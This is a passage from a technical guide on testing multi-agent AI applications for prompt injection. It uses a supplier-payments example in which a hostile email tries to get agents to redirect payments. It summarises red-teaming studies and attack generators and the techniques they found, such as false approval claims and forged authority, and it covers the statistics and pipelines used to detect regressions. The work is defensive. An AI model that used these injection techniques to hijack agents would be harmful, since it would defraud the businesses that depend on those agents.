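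On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison is between one program and hundreds of people, and GPT-Red has since beaten human testers on other scenarios. The result is still a good reason not to treat a failed automated search as proof of security.

### What the attacker learns from failure

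OpenAI's test of GPT-Red's query tool showed that feedback helps an attacker even when the number of attempts stays the same. The *Adaptive Adversaries* benchmark shows how large the effect can be. Jain and colleagues ran 945 contests of up to 15 rounds, using three models as both attackers and defenders. Only the attacker remembered earlier rounds.

| Defender | ASR, first round only | ASR, up to 15 rounds |
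|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising at round 15, so they aren't upper limits. They also depend on how the contests are scored. Jain and colleagues give a range of 8.3 to 19.0% in their conference abstract, and a broader scoring rule in the full paper raises total successes from 108 to 152.

A smaller experiment on three of the 21 scenarios gave every attacker 15 attempts. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without that history won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but the difference is still large without them.

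The defender's memory also mattered. In another experiment, defenders that started afresh each time lost 31 of 54 contests, and defenders that remembered the conversation lost 17. An intake agent that reads each supplier email in a new session is more vulnerable because it can't notice that the same stranger has already tried 14 times. Testers should give the defending agents the same memory they will have in real use.

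Jain and colleagues also saved the input sequences from 62 successful contests and replayed each one three times on every model. The sequences worked again in 67.2% of trials on the model they had originally beaten, and in 11.8% of trials on the other two. A company that switched from one of these models to another and only replayed its old attacks would, on average, see the ASR fall from 67% to 12%. It could easily mistake this drop for better security, although a live attacker can beat all three models. A single replay is also unreliable, because about a third of the trials on the original model failed even though the model had not changed.

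These contests tested whether a model would produce a forbidden output, such as approval of a fraudulent expense. The models had no working tools, so the rates don't apply directly to agents that can edit a supplier file.

### Why 7,132 attacks could teach less than 4,282

Testers who search for new attacks can still find the same one repeatedly. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this might affect a defence trained on the results.

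They began by running two earlier attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks against the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each set of attacks and attacked both copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark. They used one fixed attack and two adaptive searches that were absent from the training, and reported the result of whichever of the three did best.

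The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection did worse with reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. The strongest attack hijacked that copy on 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with supervised training, where the agent learns to copy recorded safe actions, and with a second model, Llama-8B. They also built their own generator, PIPETTE. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the strongest attack hijacked.

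| Model and training method | PISmith's attacks | RL-Hammer's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 | 11 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 10 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Training on PISmith's larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups. But the collections differed much in size only on Qwen3-4B (7,132 attacks against 4,282), where PISmith's produced the weaker defence under one training method and the stronger under the other. On Llama-8B the collections were nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671. Only the first row shows a difference of more than two tasks, 19 against 11, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two defences were equally good.

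The 40 tasks were also unusually vulnerable. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) points out that He et al. chose them because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The results show that a larger collection doesn't necessarily give a better defence, but not that it usually gives a worse one.

The explanation He and colleagues favour is repetition. Once a generator finds a technique that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, it can earn its reward by applying that technique to one task after another. Both older generators have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy its variety features by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text.

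PIPETTE rewards new techniques instead. A language model reads each successful attack and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A statistical method called dictionary learning then looks for a small set of recurring techniques that can be combined to reproduce these descriptions. When the generator finds another attack, a model grades how fully the known techniques explain it. The grade becomes a score *E* between 0 and 1, and the generator earns an extra reward of

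*r* = *s* × (1 − *E*)

where *s* is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. A reworded old technique might have an *E* of 0.9 and earn 0.1, while a mostly new technique with an *E* of 0.2 would earn 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing for being original. PIPETTE rebuilds its list of techniques at regular intervals and keeps the old ones, so the generator can't profit by going back to them.

He and colleagues tested the explanation by checking how well each generator's techniques accounted for a separate set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving early, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because nobody has compared the grading model's scores with human judgements, and the collections differed in other ways.

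PIPETTE's collection for Qwen3-4B was the largest of the three, with 8,299 attacks, and it gave the best defence. A large collection therefore did no harm when its attacks used varied techniques.

### When a weak search looks like a strong defence

He and colleagues also developed a training method that corrects the agent's individual words and actions as well as rewarding the final result. With both parts of PIPETTE in place, the two adaptive searches hijacked 0 to 10% of the 40 tasks on the three models tested this way. On GPT-OSS-20B, the better search hijacked 37 tasks before training and 4 afterwards. Fixed attacks on the same benchmark succeeded 2.2% of the time against the trained model. Qwen3-4B completed 62% of ordinary tasks before training and 65% afterwards, so its resistance to attacks did not come from refusing to do tasks.

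Some of the other trained models lost much of their usefulness. Supervised training on the older generators' attacks cut Llama-8B's success on ordinary tasks from 40% to about 16%. Part of its resistance in the table may come from being worse at completing tasks in general, including the attacker's.

The experiments also included MetaSecAlign, the defence that Nasr and colleagues had broken 96% of the time. On Llama-8B, the same kind of genetic search broke it only 12.5% of the time. But the search used a small attacker model, and it broke the undefended Llama-8B only 17.5% of the time. A tester who saw only the 12.5% might think MetaSecAlign was strong, when the undefended model resisted the search almost as well.

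The supplier-payments testers should also run their search on a copy of the application with its defences turned off. If the search rarely succeeds there, its failure on the defended version is little evidence that the defences work.

### Counting techniques as well as emails

Suppose the company has 100 stored emails that all worked on the previous version. Eighty of them claim, in various words, that someone has already approved the new account number. The other 20 use four other techniques, five emails each. If the new version resists only the false approvals, the ASR in replay falls from 100% to 20%. But an attacker needs only one working technique, and four of the five still work.

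*AutoPI* (2026) similarly argues that adaptive tests can overstate a system's security if they omit a technique, however well they search within the others. It also reports that Google's red-teaming system for Gemini 4 is rewarded for finding new manipulation techniques, not new wordings.

Testers can deduplicate their stored attacks by writing a short description of each one and grouping those with the same description. The description should leave out the supplier's name, the amount and the account number, and should say where the attack enters, what false belief or instruction it plants, and which agent acts on it. Testers should keep several wordings from each group, because small changes in wording can decide whether an attack works. They should report the share of groups with at least one success alongside the ordinary ASR.

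When it is unclear whether two attacks belong together, testers can check whether one repair stops both. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to their defenders' instructions, telling them to distrust later additions that contradict the original material. In two scenarios where the attacker forged someone's authority, successful attacks fell from 23 of 90 contests to none. In a scenario where the attacker tried to extract a secret, they stayed at 18 of 45. A test set containing only forged-authority attacks would have made the repair look completely effective.

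*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turns this check into a measure of what a test set misses. Its system, SafeAudit, has a language model write a specific rule to prevent each unsafe case in an existing benchmark. For the supplier-payments application, a rule might forbid changing an account number based on an email alone. A program picks a small set of rules that covers the benchmark, and people remove the duplicates.

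SafeAudit then generates new test cases and adds the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time. It drops each case that becomes safe. The uncovered rate is

(cases still unsafe after every rule) / (all generated cases)

Across three benchmarks and 12 simulated environments, Chen and colleagues found that more than 20% of unsafe behaviours remained uncovered. They classed about 11% of the patterns they found as new.

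SafeAudit's cases involve harmless or ambiguous requests, not attackers. In one, an agent finds two matching recipients for a payment and picks one without asking. The company could use the same method on its stored attacks, but it would have to interpret the results more carefully. A new attack might get past the rules because it uses a technique the store lacks, or because it persuades the agent to ignore a rule that should have stopped it. Someone would have to read the successful attacks to find out which. A weak model that ignores its instructions would also make any test set look incomplete, and SafeAudit's main comparison used small, older models such as GPT-4o-mini.

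### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 show how much the result depends on the kind of test. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, then trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding.

GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks, depending on the held-out test. Some of the failures may be grading errors, but some attacks in the hardest tests clearly still succeeded. When GPT-Red searched for new attacks on scenarios from the 2025 Arena, it succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. Wallace and colleagues also replayed the human attacks from that competition and, after correcting a grading mistake, found that none succeeded.

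Anyone who saw only the replay would have concluded that GPT-5.6 was immune. The under-4% figure comes from a search for new attacks, but it averages over attempts, so the share of scenarios that GPT-Red broke at least once could be higher. GPT-Red also supplied the training attacks, so an attacker with different methods might do better.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's attacks in direct chat, but failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. Attacks would reach the supplier-payments application in the same way.

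OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports further progress. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts in OpenAI's automated tests, up from 96.23%. Gray Swan tested it separately on 1,810 selected attacks from Arena competitions held earlier in 2026. The estimated chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

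The failure rate fell about 18-fold in OpenAI's own tests, from 3.77% to 0.21%, but only about threefold in Gray Swan's. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different attacks and count attempts differently. OpenAI also trained Astra with the approach it used for its internal tests, so some of the larger improvement may be specific to that kind of attacker. Gray Swan's result is probably the better guide for a company that expects strangers to attack it. However, that result comes from stored attacks, and someone searching for weaknesses in Astra itself might succeed more often.

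OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models pass them almost perfectly. For jailbreaks, it replays attacks from earlier testing periods and runs new automated searches. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

### Dividing the test budget

The supplier-payments company can follow a similar plan on a smaller scale. If it has a budget of 1,000 runs for each new version, it could reasonably start with 200 runs for a replay set, 200 for a hidden set and 600 for searching for new attacks. These proportions are a judgement, since none of the studies above compares ways of dividing a budget.

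The replay set contains attacks that the developers have already tried to defend against. Testing ten techniques, with two wordings of each and ten runs per wording, takes 200 runs. More wordings of the same technique would add little, so the set should grow mainly when testers find a new technique.

The hidden set contains working attacks that the developers have not seen. Testers use it to check whether a repair also stops attacks other than the ones it was based on. They should hide whole techniques, because if they hide individual emails at random, the developers will probably have seen a near-copy of each one. The developers should receive only the overall result. If they need to see an attack to fix the weakness it exploits, the testers move it to the replay set and add a new one to the hidden set. Public competitions such as Gray Swan's October 2026 Arena can supply new human-written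 attacks, which testers would have to adapt to supplier emails.

The 600 search runs could be split into 40 searches of 15 attempts each. The results from *Adaptive Adversaries* suggest that this is much better than 600 separate attempts. Five of the searches could target the copy without defences, to check that the generator can still find attacks. The rest should start from different techniques and use more than one attacker model. In Jain and colleagues' contests, three attacker models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. But they also used three times as many contests, so it isn't clear that using several models is better than giving the best one more contests. Using several does keep the company from relying on a single model that may refuse to try some techniques.

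The split between replay and search should depend on what the update changed. If the developers have only corrected the layout of a payment report, the company can spend most of the budget on replay. It should spend most of it on search after they introduce a new model, filter or rule about who can edit the supplier file, because the old attacks were made for defences that no longer exist. Testers should be especially suspicious of a new filter if its developers built it from the replay set, since it may block those emails and little else.

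## How many runs it takes to detect a regression

Suppose the undefended supplier-payments application pays the attacker in 12% of test runs. A new defence cuts that to 2%, but a later update raises it to 5%. The company would want to know that theft had become two and a half times as likely. But with 100 runs on each version, the testers would expect only about two successful attacks before the update and five after it. Roughly one time in six, the worse version would show no more successful attacks than the better one.

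### Why the same attack can succeed once and then fail

Models usually pick each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at zero the model always picks the word it rates most likely. Even then, commercial services can give different answers to the same request. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to how busy the server is. The server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes which word is rated most likely.

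Small differences between runs grow as agents work. The orchestrator might write "the email gives a new account number" in one run, which the records agent questions, and "new account number" in the next, which it saves. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text. Each set-up attempted the same 500 tasks ten times, and its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation.

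Refusals vary between runs, as results on ordinary tasks do. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For 32% of the prompts, the judge's verdict changed at least once. With a different judge, the figure was 27%, so some of the changes may come from the judge.

The supplier-payments testers should use the company's production settings and accept that results will vary. Lowering the temperature could make results steadier, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because it changes the behaviour being measured.

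A single run shows little about the success rate. If an attack succeeds 2% of the time on one version and 5% on another, it fails 98% and 95% of the time, so one failure barely favours either version. A success is 2.5 times as likely on the worse version, which is only weak evidence that the rate has risen. Even 20 failures in a row would happen about 8% of the time if a defence left the success rate unchanged at 12%.

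### Detecting a rise from 2% to 5%

The testers first choose how often they can tolerate a false alarm, when the update changed nothing but the new version did worse by chance, and how often they can tolerate missing a real rise in the attack success rate. A common choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The test can be one-sided, since the company won't block an update for making attacks less successful.

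If the testers run each version *n* times, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√[(0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) / *n*]

The alarm goes off when the observed rise exceeds 1.645 standard errors, which chance alone would produce about 5% of the time. For 80% power, the true rise must be another 0.842 standard errors above that threshold. The true rise of 0.03 must therefore equal 2.487 standard errors, which gives

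*n* = 2.487² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.03² ≈ 461

or about 460 independent runs of each version. Miller gives a more general formula for two-sided tests, which would need about 585 here.

| Change in the success rate | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 12% to 2% | About 80 |
| 2% to 5% | About 460 |
| 2% to 3.5% | About 1,470 |

Showing that the defence worked is much easier than noticing that it has partly stopped working. The 200 replay runs suggested earlier for each version would detect the rise to 5% only about half the time, even if all were independent. These figures also assume that the verifier makes no mistakes. A model judge's false successes would add noise and increase the number of runs needed.

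The cost of a run depends heavily on the application. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) puts a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, but the paper's own 7,605 trials cost only $227, or about 3 cents each. At those prices, 920 runs could cost from under $30 to almost $14,000. Bhardwaj recommends reporting "inconclusive" as a third verdict besides pass and fail. That would be the right verdict if the company could afford only 100 runs per version and saw two successes before the update and four after it.

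Bhardwaj also tried comparing the full record of each run, including which tools the agent used. This detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time in a test where comparing pass rates detected none. A company could use it as an early warning, but it could also flag a records agent that had become more careful, so a detected change wouldn't show that security had got worse.

### When every attack fails

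Suppose the testers run 100 attacks on the new version and all of them fail. The usual standard error of a rate, √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*], is then zero because the observed success rate *p* is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that a standard error of zero wrongly suggests certainty.

A better approach is to find the highest true rate at which 100 failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

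(1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.03

The testers can therefore rule out rates above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%. After *n* independent runs without a success, the upper limit is about 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.5% takes about 600 runs. For general use, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, which both work with small samples. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, the Bayesian limit here is also about 3%.

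A low rate per attempt may be little comfort if the attacker can keep trying. With a 2% chance on each of 50 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 64%

An attack that succeeds on 5% of tries has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries. Real attempts are rarely independent, as CAISI's tests with 25 attempts showed. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that 3.1% of single attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, as did 20.0% of attackers given 15 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, 38% of those attackers would have succeeded.

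### Why 460 runs may be worth only 69

Testers with only 23 different attacks can still get 460 runs by running each one 20 times, but they learn much less about attacks in general than they would from 460 different attacks. Suppose 22 of the attacks never work and one works 46% of the time, so the average success rate is 2%. If the testers had left out that one attack, they would have measured a rate of zero, however often they ran the others.

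The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much this matters. It is the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between attacks. It is 0 when every attack has the same chance of success, and 1 when each attack either always works or always fails. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the variance of an average over *m* items with *T* runs each as

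σ<sub>*b*</sub>² / *m* + σ<sub>*w*</sub>² / (*mT*)

where σ<sub>*b*</sub>² is the variance between items and σ<sub>*w*</sub>² is the variance between runs of the same item. Dividing this by the variance of *mT* independent runs gives the design effect,

1 + (*T* − 1) × ICC

With 20 runs per attack and an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 460 runs therefore give only as much information as 460/6.7, or about 69, independent runs, so the chance of detecting the rise to 5% falls from 80% to about 25%.

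Repeating the same 23 attacks more times would hardly help. If the ICC were 0.3, even an unlimited number of runs would give no more information than 23/0.3, or about 77, independent runs. The testers need more attacks, and the table shows how many would match 460 independent runs at that ICC.

| Runs of each attack | Attacks needed | Total runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 | 460 |
| 2 | 299 | 598 |
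| 5 | About 200 | About 1,010 |
| 20 | About 154 | About 3,080 |

The ICC of 0.3 used here is an assumption. Mustahsan and colleagues measured values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of ordinary research and reasoning tasks, and the values for attacks may differ. The company can estimate its own ICC from earlier tests, but an estimate based on a few repeats may be too high. On GAIA's hardest questions, the estimate for GPT-4o was 0.43 with two runs per question and 0.30 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues also offer a simpler standard error, but it treats all the runs as independent and would be too small here.

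Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 operating a graphical interface in 14 scenarios, with 200 attack attempts in each. Without extended thinking or extra safeguards, 0.39% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, and all the successes were in one scenario. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is only about 0.05, but with 200 attempts per scenario, the 2,800 attempts provide only as much information as about 250 independent attempts. With a safeguard added, the rate rose to 0.43%, a difference of one success, which Anthropic rightly treats as noise.

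Clustering matters less if the company only wants to know whether these 23 attacks have become more effective. It can then treat the list as fixed and count each repeat as a separate observation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), similarly distinguishes accuracy on a given benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of questions it represents. A company worried about next month's emails needs an estimate for the wider set, and even the corrected figure assumes that the stored attacks resemble those emails.

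### Running the same attacks on both versions

The testers can recover much of the lost precision by running the same attacks on both versions. An attack that does well against the old version will probably do well against the new one, so comparing each attack with itself removes much of the variation between attacks. Miller recommends this kind of paired comparison whenever two models face the same questions. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 and equal variances, Miller's formula halves the variance of the difference. (The paper's worked example says a third, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.)

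Suppose the testers run 23 attacks 20 times on each version and get these results:

| Attack | Successes, old version | Successes, new version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | +4 |
| B | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| C | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| D | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| E | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| F | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| G | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| H | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Other 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 23 | +14 |

A sign-flip test suits these data. If the update made no difference, each change could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The eight changes have 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, equally likely combinations of signs. Only five give a total of +14 or more: the one where every change is positive, and the four where a single change of size 1 is negative. The probability of a result at least this bad is therefore 5/256, or about 2%, so the test raises an alarm at the 5% level.

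Other ways of analysing the same results give quite different answers:

| Analysis | Standard error of the 3-point rise | Chance of such a rise if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all runs as independent | 1.2 points | 0.6% |
| Group runs by attack, without pairing | 2.4 points | About 10% |
| Pair the versions by attack | 1.3 points | About 2% |

The top row overstates the evidence about attacks in general, and the middle row discards the information that both versions faced the same attacks.

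The sign-flip test also avoids a dispute about small samples. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust for related questions but require many groups. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that these standard errors were unreliable with small samples, and they prefer a Bayesian model. Their objection applies here because there are only 23 attacks. The sign-flip test needs no large-sample approximation, but the testers must flip related attacks together. If A and B are two wordings of one technique, flipping them together leaves only 128 combinations, and the probability rises to 5/128, or about 4%.

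If testers have hundreds of attacks and run each one once per version, they can use McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend. It counts only the attacks whose outcome differed between versions. In an adaptive search, each attempt depends on the last, so testers should count the whole search as one observation. The library *evalci* (2026) handles both clustered and paired comparisons.

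Pairing works best when the testers run both versions on the same nights. If they compare tonight's results with last month's, a change the model's provider made in between could look like an effect of the update. Both versions also need the same threat model, number of attempts and definition of success.

### False alarms in nightly tests

If the company runs a fresh test every night with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 79% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup>) of getting at least one false alarm in 30 nights, even if the application never changes. Over a year it would get about 18, and staff would probably start ignoring them. The testers can check the actual false-alarm rate by splitting runs of a single version into two groups and comparing them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test in its method.

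Pooling the results from all the nights so far doesn't solve the problem if the testers check for significance every night and stop when they find it. Each check is another opportunity for random variation to produce a significant result. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied this in a 1969 paper, which *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (2026) cites. Sequential methods let testers check the results as often as they like while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm within the chosen limit.

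One such method uses an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing is wrong. Suppose the company will tolerate a success rate of up to 2% and wants to detect a rise to 5%. The testers start with a score of 1. After each successful attack they multiply it by 0.05/0.02, or 2.5. After each failure they multiply it by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. At a true rate of 2%, the average multiplier is

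0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × (0.95/0.98) = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow on average. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains that a test can reject at level α when the e-value reaches 1/α. For a 5% limit, the alarm goes off at 20. The chance that the score ever gets there is at most 5% if the true rate is 2% or less, however many nights the test runs.

After 200 runs with four successes, the score would be about 0.09. With ten, it would be about 26 and the alarm would already have gone off. If the true rate were 5%, the alarm would take about 200 runs on average, or ten nights at 20 runs a night. A single test of fixed length against the same 2% limit would need about 190 runs for 80% power, so checking every night adds few runs here. Both tests need fewer than 460 runs because they compare the new version with a fixed limit, not another measured rate.

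The testers can save more runs by using Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which also stops when the score falls low enough to count as a pass. With the same 5% and 80% targets, it would need roughly 110 to 140 runs on average. Bhardwaj reports that it cut the number of trials by 78% in tests on ordinary agent tasks. The saving depends on how far the true rate is from the limit, so 78% isn't a reliable figure for the company's budget.

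The 5% limit applies to each version, because the testers reset the score to 1 after every update. With a new version each week, they should expect at most two or three false alarms a year.

The guarantee also depends on how the testers choose attacks. If they run one attack 20 times in a row, an early success makes the next one more likely, and the score can grow too fast. They can avoid this by picking an attack at random from the whole stock before each run. They can also score each independent block of related runs as a unit, as *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) does in tests of models that read financial charts.

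### Statistical alarms and hard rules

Some events are serious enough that the company doesn't need to know whether they have become more common. For example, it might block any release in which a verifier confirms that money reached the attacker's account, because one confirmed transfer proves that the attack can work. A failed rerun shouldn't clear the release, because working attacks often fail on a second try, as they did in the Arena reruns.

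The company can't sensibly apply this rule and a 2% tolerance to the same event. A version that pays the attacker 2% of the time has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing 460 independent runs without a transfer, so the rule would block the version before the update as well as the one after. The company could instead require a person to approve the first payment to any changed account. It could then apply the rule to transfers that get past that person, and use the statistical test to track how often the agents ask to pay the attacker. A rise from 2% to 5% would mean that the application was relying more on the human check, even if no money had moved.

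Passing the hard rule is much weaker evidence than failing it. After 460 independent runs without a transfer, the true transfer rate could still be as high as about 0.65%. If the runs instead came from 23 attacks with an ICC of 0.3, it could be as high as about 4%. The rule also gives developers a reason to want fewer tests, since every extra run could block their release, so the company should choose the attacks and the number of runs before testing starts.

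## Building a continuous testing pipeline

A company that releases a new version every week can't plan each round of tests by hand. It needs a pipeline, an automated series of steps that starts when someone changes the application and ends with a decision to release the new version or hold it back. Software teams have long used pipelines to catch ordinary bugs, but agents are harder to test this way because the same test can pass once and fail the next time, and an improvement in one agent can hide a fault in another.

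### One change from build to release

A change to any agent's model, prompt, tools, permissions or memory rules should start a new build of the supplier-payments application. This applies to large changes, such as moving all four agents to a newer model, and to small ones. For example, if the records agent keeps its notes for 90 days instead of 30, a false claim has longer to do damage.

The pipeline should start each run by restoring the same snapshot of the test environment: the supplier file, the mailbox, the approval records, a fake bank ledger, the agents' memories and the clock. The snapshot should include several months of ordinary invoices, because an agent's history can change how easy it is to attack, as it did on Microsoft's internal platform.

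Health checks come next, because a broken test environment can look like a secure application. They confirm that the hostile email reaches the intake agent, that the tools respond, and that every supplier named in the tests exists, since missing items spoiled some AgentRedBench scenarios. They also rerun the verifier on its hand-made histories, and the pipeline stops if the verifier gets any wrong.

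The application then does ordinary work with no attack present. After that, the pipeline replays the stored attacks and searches for new ones. The verifier inspects the supplier file and the ledger after each run, and a model judge handles only what a program can't decide.

The company should write its release rules before testing starts. These rules might block a version if money gets past the human check, if attacks succeed significantly more often, or if the system does worse at ordinary work. If there are too few runs to tell, the pipeline should report "inconclusive" and prompt for more runs.

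When a search finds a new attack, the testers rerun it, describe its technique and add it to the replay set or the hidden set. They should also store a harmless version, such as a similarly worded email from a real supplier whose bank details have changed. Without the harmless version, developers could pass the new test by making the records agent reject every email of that kind.

### What to record

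To reproduce a result, or at least to find out why it has changed, testers need a record of:

- the application's version, including each agent's instructions, tools, permissions and memory rules
- each agent's model, with its exact version name, provider, settings and the time of each call
- the starting snapshot and the clock setting
- the attack's text, its entry point and any stored attack it came from
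- the versions of the attack generator, verifier and model judge, and the number of attempts allowed
- every message and tool call, with both the true result and the result the agent received, as Vera stores them
- the final state, the verdict and any errors

The model version is the hardest item to keep constant. Companies often request a hosted model by a short name, which the provider can point to a newer version without notice. Using a dated version name helps, but the provider may still change the filters or server software around the model, and will eventually retire that version. After that, testers can rescore an old run from its saved record but can't repeat it.

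The company can watch for such changes by running a fixed set of tests every day on an unaltered build. If that build starts behaving differently, the cause probably lies with the provider. A small daily set will rarely detect a change in a low attack success rate, so testers should also compare which tools the agents call, which Bhardwaj found far more sensitive than comparing pass rates.

### Finding the agent at fault

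A whole-workflow test starts with the hostile email and ends with the ledger. It measures the harm the company cares about, but it doesn't show which agent caused a failure. A single-agent test gives one agent a fixed input and checks what it does next. A handoff test gives an agent the messages the previous agent wrote. For example, it can show whether the records agent is still told that an account number came from an unverified email.

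| Result on the new version | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| One agent does worse on a fixed input | That agent's model, instructions or permissions |
| Each agent passes alone, but a handoff test fails | What the first agent leaves out, or what the second takes on trust |
| Single-agent and handoff tests pass, but the whole workflow fails | Shared memory, timing or a route that the smaller tests don't cover |

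The new model in the supplier-payments application shows why the company needs more than the whole-workflow test. Suppose the payments agent has instructions to hold any payment to a changed account that has no approval. In the old version, the intake agent passed on the attacker's account number in 50% of attacks, and the number then reached the supplier file in 40% of those cases. When it did, the payments agent ignored its instructions and paid 10% of the time. With the new model, the intake agent passes on the number in only 10% of attacks, but the payments agent pays 30% of the time when the number is in the file.

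| Intake agent | Payments agent | Attacks that end in a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2.0% |
| New | Old | 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4% |
| Old | New | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6.0% |
| New | New | 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 1.2% |

The fall in the overall rate from 2.0% to 1.2% doesn't show that the new version is safer. An attacker who finds wording that fools the new intake agent as often as the old agent was fooled would succeed 6% of the time. An attacker who corrupts the file by another route, such as through a careless employee, would be paid 30% of the time.

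Testing the payments agent alone is a more efficient way to find this weakness than running more whole-workflow tests. Out of 1,000 whole-workflow attacks on the new version, only about 40 would reach the payments agent with a corrupted file. A single-agent test starts with a corrupted file every time, so about 50 independent runs per version would usually be enough to detect the rise from 10% to 30%.

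Testers can also use the middle rows of the table to find a fault when they don't know where to start. They can put one old agent at a time back into the new version and rerun the attacks. The measured rates may differ from the products in the table, because the new intake agent might write summaries that are more likely to convince the payments agent. In that case, the testers should examine the messages between agents as well as the agents themselves.

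### Measuring useful work beside attack success

The attack success rate (ASR) can fall because the application is broken. Suppose 5% of attacks succeed, and then a faulty update makes 40% of runs crash at random. The ASR falls to 3%, though the agents are no better at resisting attacks. Benign task success, the share of ordinary tasks that the application completes correctly, would also fall sharply, which would reveal the problem.

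If only one ordinary task in 50 involves a change of bank details, an application that refuses all such changes can still score 98% overall, so the company should report those tasks separately. It should also mix hostile emails with ordinary invoices in some runs, because an attack that makes the agents abandon a day's payments does harm even if it steals nothing.

The release report for the new model might look like this:

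| Test | Old version | New version | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoices paid correctly | 96% | 95% | Pass |
| Genuine bank changes handled correctly | 92% | 91% | Pass |
| Whole-workflow attacks that end in a payment | 2.0% | 1.2% | Pass |
| Payments to a corrupted account, payments agent alone | 10% | 30% | Block |

The company could keep the new model for the intake agent and return the payments agent to the old one. That is a new combination, so it has to go through the pipeline too.

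### CART, a search that learns from each result

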